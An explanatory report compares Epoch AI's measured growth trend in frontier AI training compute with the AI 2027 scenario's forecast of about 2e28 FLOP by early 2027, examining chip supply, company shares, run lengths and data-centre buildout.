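# Forecasts of the computing used in the largest AI training runs through 2027

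## What training compute is, and the growth trend Epoch AI measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, so researchers track it, and the European Union's AI Act uses it to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Training compute has grown very quickly since the start of the decade, when the largest model, GPT-3, took about 3e23 operations (a 3 followed by 23 zeros). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, identifies Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It took about 5e26 operations, more than 1,600 times as many as GPT-3.

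People often refer to two forecasts of how large the biggest training runs will be by 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, starts from chip production, estimates the leading company's share of the chips, and arrives at a run of about 2e28 operations by early 2027. The other forecast extends a trend measured by Epoch AI, which found that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Both methods use the same terms, and much of the confusion in comparing them comes from using those terms loosely.

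### Counting the operations in a training run

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.

A training run is the computation that produces one model, from the start of pretraining to the end of post-training, excluding earlier experiments. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything after that, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article from the AI company Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

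It is not always clear which computation belongs to a training run. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, point out that developers now train models on text that other models have generated, and that some training methods consist largely of running the model rather than updating it. They recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the deployed model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, with specific exclusions. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, instead puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column when fine-tuning is a distinct phase that starts from a finished base model. Two totals for the same model can therefore differ without either being wrong, and the difference grows as post-training grows.

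For a run on known hardware, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a simple formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Peak speed is the speed listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of about 1e15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Because companies own many kinds of chip, forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Dean puts Nvidia's later B200 at about 2.5e15 FLOP per second, so one B200 counts as 2.5 H100e.

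Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips across the network, and because developers cannot split every calculation evenly among thousands of processors. Large runs often reach 30 to 40%.

Dean's estimate of a single OpenAI pretraining run in 2024 makes a convenient worked example. It assumes 100,000 H100s running for four months, which is about 10.4 million seconds. At 30% utilisation:

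100,000 × 1e15 × 0.30 × 1.04e7 ≈ 3e26 FLOP

The result of this calculation depends on the number format, because a chip works faster when each number takes up fewer bits. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the H100's peak at 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The same chips running for the same four months at the same utilisation would perform about 6e26 operations with 8-bit numbers, though each operation would handle a coarser number. Dean gives the early-2027 run as 2e28 FLOP, or 4e28 FLOP at 8-bit precision. Comparing the 8-bit figure with someone else's 16-bit estimate would make the run look twice as large as it should.

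Epoch AI's database does not correct for this and counts all operations equally, whatever their format. When developers move from 16-bit to 8-bit training, part of the measured growth can come from the switch alone. The switch adds a one-time factor of at most two, or about five months of growth at the rates below. That is too small to account for the trend, but it can easily distort a comparison between two individual runs.

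### Estimating runs that developers do not disclose

Leading developers rarely publish the compute used to train their models, so most figures for recent frontier models are outside estimates. One way to estimate compute is with the hardware formula. For ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1e21 FLOP.

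It prefers a different route when it knows a model's size and the amount of training data, because then it need not guess the utilisation. When a language model processes one token (a word or piece of a word), each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

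training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

Training a model with one trillion parameters on a single pass through 50 trillion tokens would need 3e26 FLOP, the same as in the H100 example. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count toward the total.

Developers often disclose neither the hardware they used nor the model's size, so Epoch's researchers estimate compute from benchmark scores instead. For each benchmark, they fit a curve relating score to compute using models whose compute they know, such as Meta's Llama 3, then read off the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. This assumes the undisclosed model turned compute into ability about as efficiently as the reference models did. If its developer used better methods, it could have reached the same scores with less compute, and the estimate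 will be too high. There is reason to think this happens. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, and that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 1e26 FLOP.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how certain they are. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. The estimate for GPT-4, the most common starting point for extrapolations, is graded "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports about the model's hardware and training time.

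### The 2024 trend study

Errors of that size would make a trend fitted to two or three models unreliable, but they matter less with hundreds of models, provided they do not drift in one direction over time. Epoch AI's 2024 study had 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, up from 98 in its analysis two years earlier. A model counts as notable if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, appeared in a highly cited paper, had historical importance or reached many users. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, so the slope gives a constant annual growth factor, and obtained confidence intervals by refitting the line to random resamples of the data. Across all notable models, training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 per year.

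Many notable models are small, however, and a forecast of the largest run needs the trend among the largest models. The study defines a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The training compute of these models grew by 5.3 times a year over the whole period. Any cut-off from the top five to the top twenty gives a similar rate, between 5.15 and 5.44. But the institute's older definition, which picked out models well above the average of their time, would have given 3.7 on the same data.

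| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier models after the slowdown | from about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Ten largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
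| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta AI's largest models | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

The intervals are 90% intervals, but the study labels those for language models and for Meta inconsistently, as 90% in its text and 80% in its summary.

Growth in the training compute of frontier models slowed around 2018, so a single growth rate does not fit the whole period well. Since then, 4.2 times a year fits better. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up easily, whereas runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. The slower rate is the least certain number in the study. It excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulated games. With them included, growth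 since 2018 falls to 3.3 times a year (2.8 to 4.1). Excluding them seems right for a forecast about language models, but it is a judgement.

Between June 2017 and May 2024, the training compute of language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year, far faster than in the field as a whole. Much of that growth was catching up, as language models started small and reached the field's frontier around the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020. From then on, the compute of the ten largest language models grew by a factor of about 5.0 a year.

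The headline rate of 4 to 5 times a year summarizes several slopes rather than the result of one regression. Together, these slopes are good evidence for the trend. The rates for the field, its frontier, the largest language models and two of the three companies all fall between 4 and 5.3, even though the field changed its methods several times in the period. Calculating them also requires no assumptions about which company will lead, what it will earn or how many chips it can buy. However, the rows overlap heavily. GPT-4, for example, is a notable model, a frontier model, a language model and an OpenAI model, so the agreement between rows is weaker evidence than seven independent measurements would be.

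### Projecting from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Epoch AI also checked the growth rate against models whose training compute it had estimated. Starting from GPT-3, which used 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, it calculated how much compute the largest model should have used when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and when Google released Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1e25 FLOP for the first date and 4e25 for the second, while growth of 5 times a year gives 3e25 and 8e25. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2e25 and 5e25 FLOP, fall within these ranges.

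This test is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were in the data that produced the growth rate. The researchers therefore repeated the exercise with only the models released before June 2020, and found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. These rates allow a fairer test of how well this kind of extrapolation works when the answer is still unknown. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to choose a rate between 3 and 7. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates puts the largest model of March 2023 between about 7e24 and 7e25 FLOP. GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the range spans a factor of ten after less than three years.

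Epoch AI's later figures are consistent with this trend. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase is about 10,000 times. A separate summary of Epoch AI's findings gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the annual factor. The new figure covers only language models and tracks the five largest rather than the ten largest, so it is most comparable to the 5.0 in the 2024 study, and the change from "4 to 5" to "5" need not mean that growth has sped up. The interval covers uncertainty about past growth, not the chance that growth will change.

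### Extending the trend to 2027

Compound growth from GPT-4 gives a figure to set beside the AI 2027 forecast. With 2e25 FLOP in March 2023 and growth by a factor g each year, the largest run t years later uses

2e25 × g^t FLOP

If training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, the largest run in March 2027, four years after GPT-4's release, would use 256 to 625 times GPT-4's compute, or between 5e27 and 1.3e28 FLOP. By December 2027, the range would be 1.4e28 to 4.2e28 FLOP. These figures were calculated for this report, and Epoch AI has not issued them as a forecast.

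Small differences in the growth rate compound. If compute grows sixfold a year, the top of the current interval, the March 2027 figure would be 2.6e28. If it grows 3.3-fold, the rate since 2018 with the AlphaGo systems included, the figure would be 2.4e27. By this arithmetic, the largest run would pass Dean's 2e28 in mid-2027 with fivefold annual growth, and around March 2028 with fourfold growth.

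The starting point is uncertain too. The error band for a speculative estimate is a factor of 31, equal to about two years of growth at 5 times a year. Starting from Gemini Ultra instead of GPT-4 gives somewhat lower but close results, 4.5e27 to 9.3e27 by March 2027 and 1.3e28 to 3.1e28 by December. This is some evidence that the GPT-4 figure is not far off, although the comparison would not reveal an error that affected both estimates.

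Epoch AI recommends the 4 to 5 times figure as a baseline, to be adjusted for bottlenecks or speed-ups. The adjustments matter because the growth came from using more chips, running them for longer and buying faster ones, and none of these can increase forever. In later work on limits to scaling through 2030, Epoch AI estimated that a network of data centres across the United States could draw enough power for runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. The extrapolated figure for December 2027 already reaches the bottom of that range.

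### How many models would pass 1e26 FLOP

In May 2025 Epoch AI published a forecast that includes some of these limits, but for a different quantity, the number of notable models that would exceed given amounts of training compute. The forecast first estimates the largest run of each year from the money spent on the cluster, the performance that money buys and the length of the run. It then distributes other models below that maximum in the pattern seen since 2010, and counts how many exceed a given threshold. It treats a model and later versions built on the same base as one entry, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which was built from it, are counted once.

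The first model in the data trained with more than 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The median scenario has about 30 such models by the start of 2027. It assumes that training compute keeps growing by a factor of 4.6 a year and that the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. The researchers first assumed about $300 billion, but lowered it after adding up the electricity that all the projected runs would need.

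The conservative scenario has about 10 models above 1e26 FLOP by 2027. In it, companies finish the clusters already under construction, but progress is disappointing, so the largest cluster costs only $30 billion by 2030 and only about three models a year come near the frontier. The aggressive scenario has about 80 models above 1e26 FLOP by 2027. In it, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and by 2030 the largest cluster costs $1 trillion and more than 50 models are near the frontier. For the next few years, the number of models above the threshold depends heavily on how many developers keep up with the leader, so it is a poor indicator of the size of the largest run.

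In the same scenarios, the first model above 1e28 FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive case, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative one. The median date is later than April 2027, when growth of 4.6 times a year from GPT-4 would pass 1e28. Part of the gap may arise because the projection counts models only once they are public, and part comes from estimating the largest run from spending and hardware instead of starting from GPT-4. A run of 2e28 FLOP by early 2027, as Dean forecasts, would match or exceed even the aggressive case.

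## How the AI 2027 forecast reaches 2e28 FLOP

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario of how AI might develop from then until the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds a series of models from Agent-0 to Agent-4, each of which helps with the research that produces the next. By December 2027 in the story, AI is far better than people at every cognitive task. Separate supplements give the reasoning behind the story's numbers. Dean, then finishing a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at Harvard, wrote the one on compute.

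The calculation in that supplement is a long multiplication:

training compute = world stock of AI chips × leading company's share × share used for training × speed × utilisation × time

With the stock measured in H100e, the speed is 1e15 FLOP per second. Most of the supplement is about the first three factors.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Dean estimates that the world's stock of AI chips was 10 million H100e in March 2025 and will reach 100 million by December 2027, growing about 2.25 times a year. The starting figure is based on sales. Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million H100e in 2023, which Dean took to be 60% of the market, with Google's own chips making up most of the rest, so the total for the year was 2 million. Annual production then rises to 5 million in 2024, 11 million in 2025, 25 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027. More than half of the computing power in the final stock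 would come from chips less than a year old.

Production grows because factories make better chips and more of them. Dean takes the rate of chip improvement, 1.35 times a year, from Epoch AI's historical figure and checks it against Nvidia's plans. Dean projects that Nvidia's Rubin chip, which should be in wide use by 2027, will be six times as fast as the H100. The Rubin also has about 2.4 times as much silicon, so performance per unit of area rises only 2.5 times in three years, or about 1.35 times a year. Dean measures improvement by area because the other half of the calculation counts the chip area that factories produce, and the extra area of a larger chip would otherwise be counted twice.

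That area grows by a factor of 1.65 each year. To find this rate, Dean considered three stages of production and looked for the one most likely to limit the rest.

Factories make chips on discs of silicon called wafers, each of which holds many chips. In 2023, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, had enough capacity on its two relevant production processes for about 70 million chips the size of an H100. AI chips took up about 2 million of those, or 3%. Dean's forecast for 2027 is equivalent to 25 million H100-sized chips, or 36% of the 2023 capacity. Wafer supply therefore does not limit growth until after 2027, when Dean expects it to slow growth to about 1.25 times a year.

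Advanced packaging is in tighter supply. An AI chip needs very dense connections between its processor and its memory, and TSMC makes them on specialised production lines whose capacity already goes mostly to AI chips. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. It is made by stacking several memory chips vertically, and it can feed data to the processor much faster than ordinary memory. SK Hynix of South Korea makes about 60% of it.

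Capacity for both packaging and memory grew about 2.5 times in 2024, but the suppliers expected slower growth afterwards. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 1.6 times a year through 2026, and SK Hynix projected that demand for its memory would grow at the same rate. Dean expected both companies to double their output each year instead, then divided that growth rate by 1.2 because newer chips need more difficult packaging and taller memory stacks. Both adjustments are guesses, but they nearly cancel, so the resulting rate of 1.65 is close to the suppliers' 1.6.

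Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives about 2.2. In the scenario, AI helps to design specialised chips in 2027, and the small extra gain from this brings the total to 100 million H100e. That gain is the only part of the chip forecast that depends on the scenario's events.

### The leading company's share

Dean models the leading company on OpenAI and infers its computing from its reported costs. In a forum comment written before the scenario appeared, Dean, posting as romeo, reasoned that $6 billion of computing in 2024, at $2.50 an hour for each H100, would pay for an average of 274,000 chips that year. The supplement uses a slightly lower average of 250,000, with 460,000 by December, or about 5% of the world's 8.5 million H100e. Epoch AI has since estimated 386,000 H100e for OpenAI in 2024, which is lower than the supplement's December figure, but not by enough to matter much here.

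AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company will have 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing by December 2027. The company's share grows about 1.5-fold a year and the world's total grows 2.25-fold, so the company's own computing grows 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold in three years.

The forecast requires other users to lose share. Dean expects Microsoft and Amazon to build data centres quickly for OpenAI and Anthropic, and smaller cloud companies to fall behind. Other American users drop from 23% of the world's AI computing to 11%, and users in the rest of the world drop from 18% to 11%. From late 2026 the leading company also builds its own data centres, spending about $90 billion to acquire 6% of the world's AI computing.

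This step is less certain than the chip forecast. Factory capacity limits how many chips the world can make, but one company's share has no comparable constraint and depends on how much investors will pay and how far ahead the company is. Dean calls this step "a relatively high point of uncertainty" and suggests reading the figures as applying to any of the top one to three companies.

### From computing to training runs

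In the AI 2027 forecast, the leading company uses 40% of its computing for training each year from 2024 to 2026. In 2026, another 28% goes to serving customers and 20% to generating synthetic data, which is text that existing models write for new ones to learn from. Training's share then falls to 30% in early 2027 and 20% by the end of the year. By then, AI systems are doing much of the company's research and need computing to test their ideas, so the share used for experiments grows from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027. The company's total computing grows fast enough that the amount used for training still rises during 2027, from about 2.1 million H100e in the first quarter to 3 million in the last.

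Dean combines these figures into a table of runs:

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Company's share | Share used for training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 40% | 1e27 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 18M | 9% | 40% | 4e27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 38M | 14% | 36% | 2e28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar 2027 to Aug 2027 | 60M | 16% | 24% | +1e28 |
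| Agent-4 | Aug 2027 to Dec 2027 | 80M | 18% | 20% | +1e28 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, the company spends 2027 post-training its large model from 2026 instead of starting another large pretraining run. By the end of the year, the total training compute behind Agent-4 is about 4e28 FLOP.

The scenario's account of late 2025 also includes a figure of 1e28 FLOP, but this is the amount of training compute OpenBrain's new data centres could provide, not the size of an actual training run. A footnote in *AI 2027* explains that the data centres hold 2.5 million H100e and would take 150 days to reach that figure. In the table, training compute does not pass 1e28 FLOP until Agent-2. In a later comment on the forecast, romeo notes that an early version of Agent-2 is at 1e28 FLOP in late 2026.

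### What the 2e28 includes

The Agent-2 row can be recalculated from its own entries. The company has 14% of 38 million H100e and uses 36% of that for training, which comes to about 1.9 million H100e. Over a full year, or 3.15e7 seconds, at 30% utilisation:

1.9e6 × 1e15 × 0.30 × 3.15e7 ≈ 1.8e28 FLOP

This rounds to the 2e28 in the table. The supplement is inconsistent about utilisation. It uses 30% for the company's yearly computing budget, 40% in one chart, and, in a note about 2024, 35% for pretraining and 20% for post-training. These rates would put Agent-2 between about 1.6e28 and 2.4e28 FLOP, which still rounds to 2e28.

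More importantly, Dean assigns all of the company's training chips to one model for a full year, leaving none for smaller models, failed runs or abandoned versions. The 2e28 FLOP is therefore the company's total training compute for the year.

In Dean's account of 2024, OpenAI's training budget was 40% of 250,000 H100e, or about 1e27 FLOP. Dean identifies two uses of that budget, the four-month pretraining run of 3e26 FLOP described earlier and two and a half months of reinforcement learning, each on 100,000 H100s. Together they took up only about 54% of the chip time available for training. If the largest run of 2026 used a similar share of that year's budget, it would use about 1e28 FLOP.

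Most of the 2e28 FLOP is also for post-training. Dean allocates 60% of training compute to post-training in 2026 and 90% in early 2027, which leaves roughly 6e27 FLOP for pretraining Agent-2. The 2e28 excludes synthetic data, which the company budgets separately. Counting it as training would increase the total by about half.

Agent-2's training period is also unusually long. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to expect that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Training for nine months on the same chips would use 1.4e28 FLOP.

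A single run of this size would also need very good networks. The equivalent of 1.9 million H100s is about 770,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would draw about 1.3 gigawatts. Dean doubted that OpenAI's data centres in 2024 were well enough connected for a run on more than about 100,000 H100s. In the scenario, OpenBrain overcomes this limit by spending billions of dollars on fibre-optic links between its sites.

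The 2e28 figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate of Agent-2's training run than as a central one. An early check by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, supports this reading. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), he judged that compute had mostly grown on schedule in 2025, except possibly for the largest training run.

### Spending, revenue and power

Dean also projects what all this would cost and how much electricity it would need:

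| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| Leading company's compute cost | $6B | $16B | $40B | $100B |
| World spending on AI data centres | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |
| Power for AI data centres worldwide | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

The company's computing grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, but its spending grows by a factor of only about 2.4 because performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.4. By December 2027 the company uses around 10 gigawatts, or 0.8% of American generating capacity, and AI as a whole uses about 3.5%.

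These figures are approximate. Another table in the supplement lists the company's compute spending as $30 billion in 2026 and $120 billion in 2027, and the scenario gives the company's 2026 revenue as $35 billion.

The revenue forecast relies partly on research by the forecasting company FutureSearch on how quickly the fastest-growing companies went from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. The leading company would make that jump in four years, which would be a record, though the time required has been falling. In another forum comment, romeo defends the $140 billion for 2027 only on the condition that AI becomes as capable as in the scenario, and agrees that it would not be a good median forecast otherwise.

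Dean builds the table of runs from chips and shares alone. The revenue and spending figures show only whether the company could afford its share. In 2026 it just about could, since revenue of $45 billion covers $40 billion of computing but leaves little for salaries and other expenses. If revenue fell short, the company would have to raise the difference from investors or use fewer chips.

### Why the scenario is not a median forecast

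Dean labels each part of the supplement by how well founded it is. Chip production and the division of chips among companies are "uncertain but informed", while the split between training and other uses is "a best guess not an informed forecast". The table of runs and the financial projections also carry the "informed" label, but Dean writes in the summary that they are far more conditional on the rapid progress in the scenario. The table depends directly on the split between training and other uses, so the 2e28 figure is partly based on a best guess. If Dean had guessed 18% for training instead of 36%, the forecast of Agent-2's training compute would have been half as large.

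Another reason not to read the figure as a median estimate is that AI 2027 describes a single path in detail, one its authors considered among the most likely. The most likely value, or mode, can be quite different from the median, which has even odds on either side. In forecasts of when a technology will arrive, the median is often later than the mode because the technology cannot arrive before today but could take decades.

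*AI 2027* bases its timing on when an AI will be able to do the work of the best human programmers in AI research, only faster and more cheaply. It reports that in its timelines model, the most likely year for this was 2027 and the median was 2028. The authors' own median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2030. romeo describes the scenario as "not a median forecast but a modal forecast", on the faster side of what the team expected.

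How much this affects the compute figures depends on the date. AI 2027 considers its forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. Three-quarters of Agent-2's training period falls in 2026. Slower AI progress would probably still reduce the figure somewhat, since disappointing products would make it harder to pay for 14% of the world's AI computing.

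Slower AI progress could raise or lower the computing used for training in late 2027. The company would have fewer chips but might use a larger share of them for training. In the forecast, training falls to 20% of the company's computing only because AI has taken over so much of its research. If that did not happen, the company might keep training at 40%, and with the same number of chips, the additions for Agent-3 and Agent-4 would total about 4e28 FLOP instead of 2e28. The supplement gives no range for any of its runs that would show which effect would be larger.

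### The two forecasts side by side

The trend columns below start from GPT-4 and apply Epoch AI's growth rates of 4 and 5 times a year, as in the previous section. The AI 2027 column gives the running total for the leading company's newest model.

| Date | AI 2027 | Trend at 4x a year | Trend at 5x a year | AI 2027 relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1e27 (Agent-0) | 4.0e26 | 6.5e26 | 1.5 to 2.5 times |
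| February 2026 | 4e27 (Agent-1) | 1.1e27 | 2.2e27 | 1.8 to 3.5 times |
| March 2027 | 2e28 (Agent-2) | 5.1e27 | 1.3e28 | 1.6 to 3.9 times |
| December 2027 | 4e28 (with both additions) | 1.4e28 | 4.2e28 | 1.0 to 2.8 times |

AI 2027's forecast for March 2027 is well above the trend. Its forecast for December is near the top of the trend's range if Agent-3 and Agent-4 count as continuations of Agent-2. If each addition counts as a separate run, the largest is still Agent-2's, at 2e28 FLOP, which is in the lower half of the range.

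AI 2027 is higher than the trend forecast mainly because it starts higher. Its training compute grows by about 5.1 times a year between Agent-0 and Agent-2, close to the faster of the two trend rates, then slows to about 2.5 times a year after March 2027. Agent-0's compute is already 1.5 times the faster trend line in May 2025, and Agent-2's is 1.6 times that line almost two years later. The high start is largely because Dean assigns the company's whole training budget to Agent-0, while Epoch AI's trend describes the compute of individual models.

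Epoch AI dates a model by its release, while Dean's table uses the end of training. By Dean's account, GPT-4 was in training in mid-2022, and it came out more than half a year later. If Agent-2 finished training in March 2027 and came out in September, the trend to compare it with would be 1.0e28 to 2.8e28 FLOP, a range that includes 2e28.

In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret and uses it for research. The largest model it has released by March 2027 is Agent-1, trained with about 4e27 FLOP. A database of released models would therefore show OpenBrain slightly below Epoch AI's trend, even though it had trained a model well above that trend.

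## Whether chips, spending and data centres are growing as assumed

Until March 2027, training compute grows about as fast in AI 2027 as in Epoch AI's trend. Whether growth can stay that fast depends on chips, money and how long training runs last.

### Where the growth comes from

Epoch AI found that, in the largest training runs since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, run length by 1.53 and chip speed by 1.41. More chips therefore account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Multiplied together, the three rates give growth of 3.6 times a year, below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because its database lacks some of these figures for many models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 machines, also attributes the growth mainly to larger clusters, the biggest of which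 had more than 100,000 chips.

AI 2027 instead starts from the leading company's total computing, which Dean expects to grow 3.4 times a year through better chips, more chips and a larger share of them. Dean accounts for run length later, when converting computing into training runs. Agent-1 trains for eight months on about 650,000 H100e, and Agent-2 for twelve months on about 1.9 million. The threefold increase in chips and the longer run together raise training compute 4.4-fold.

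Both accounts therefore depend on longer runs. If a company's computing grows 3.4 times a year, it needs another factor of about 1.5 to make its largest run five times bigger each year. Lengthening runs by 1.4 times a year supplies most of that. The company could instead give training a larger share of its chips, but a share that starts at 40% and grows 1.5 times a year reaches 100% in under two and a half years, leaving no chips for customers or experiments.

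### Why runs may not get much longer

Epoch AI puts the nine-month limit mentioned earlier at 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The argument concerns a developer who wants the best possible model by a given date. If chips and methods together improve at a constant rate g, and the developer keeps the ones it started with, a run of length T is worth an amount proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

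which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance each year. That gives

T = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years ≈ 8.6 months

At this length, one more month adds about 12% to the computation, but starting a month earlier makes all of it about 12% less effective. Most of the uncertainty in the limit comes from how fast methods improve, which Epoch AI estimates at a factor of 2 to 6 a year. The limit would be twelve months at a factor of 2 and under six months at a factor of 6.

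Agent-2's twelve months of training are longer than the central estimate but within the interval. The assumption that a developer keeps its original chips and methods is also too strict. Epoch AI points out that companies can add new chips partway through a run. Because most of Agent-2's compute goes to post-training, the company could also divide the work into stages and adopt better methods between them. A year of training in stages is less implausible than a year of uninterrupted pretraining.

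The largest language models have trained for about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 (the higher figure of 1.53 covers a longer period). At 1.4 times a year, run length would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from 4 to 5 times a year to between 2.9 and 3.6, unless developers built clusters faster or spread runs across several of them. This slowdown would lower the extrapolated figure for December 2027 by less than a fifth if it began in May 2027, but by more than half if it began in August 2025.

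### Lead times for larger data centres

Larger data centres take longer to build. Edelman and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, estimate that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A developer can rent up to $30 million of chips almost at once and buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and sites costing $10 billion to $30 billion, which may need new power plants, take two to three years. For a $300 billion project, chipmakers would have to build new factories, which takes four to five years.

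Investors are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars before they see returns on their previous investment, so longer lead times delay each later investment. If OpenAI's spending trend continued, it would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho expect one around 2035 because they account for growing lead times.

They apply this argument to a company's total computing. In September 2025 they thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two more years if developers gave training a larger share of their chips. In AI 2027, that share falls during 2027 instead.

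Data centre growth shows little sign of slowing so far. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The record was 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025. At the same pace, it would reach 1.9 million, the average Dean assigns to Agent-2, around January 2027. That is near the end of Agent-2's training period, so a company training it would still have to link several sites for most of the run, as OpenBrain does in the scenario.

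Because lead times are two to three years, companies must already have started work on the largest sites that will operate in 2027. Longer lead times are therefore a stronger reason to expect slower growth from 2028 than to lower a forecast for 2027.

### AI 2027's inputs against the latest figures

The table compares Dean's inputs with estimates from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and its later databases. The figure for cloud companies' spending comes from Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

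| Input | AI 2027 | Actual or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18M H100e | 20M sold, of which 12M to 16M running |
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2026 | 40M H100e | about 52M sold, at current growth |
| Leading company's average computing, 2025 | 1M H100e | about 0.9M (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's average computing, 2026 | 4M H100e | about 3.8M if OpenAI quadruples again |
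| Leading company's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5B or $16B | $16B (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $30B or $40B | $50B planned (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $50B by end of 2026 | nearly $45B by May 2026 (Anthropic) |
| World spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600B | nearly $700B by the largest cloud companies, not all for AI |
| Leading company's power | 10 GW by December 2027 | 1.9 GW at end of 2025, 5 to 6 GW forecast for end of 2026 (OpenAI) |
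| Power for AI worldwide, 2026 | 29 GW | roughly 30 GW by July |

Most inputs are close to the forecast or ahead of it, but the figures for the end of 2026 are projections, and some of the agreement depends on how they are calculated.

### Chip sales

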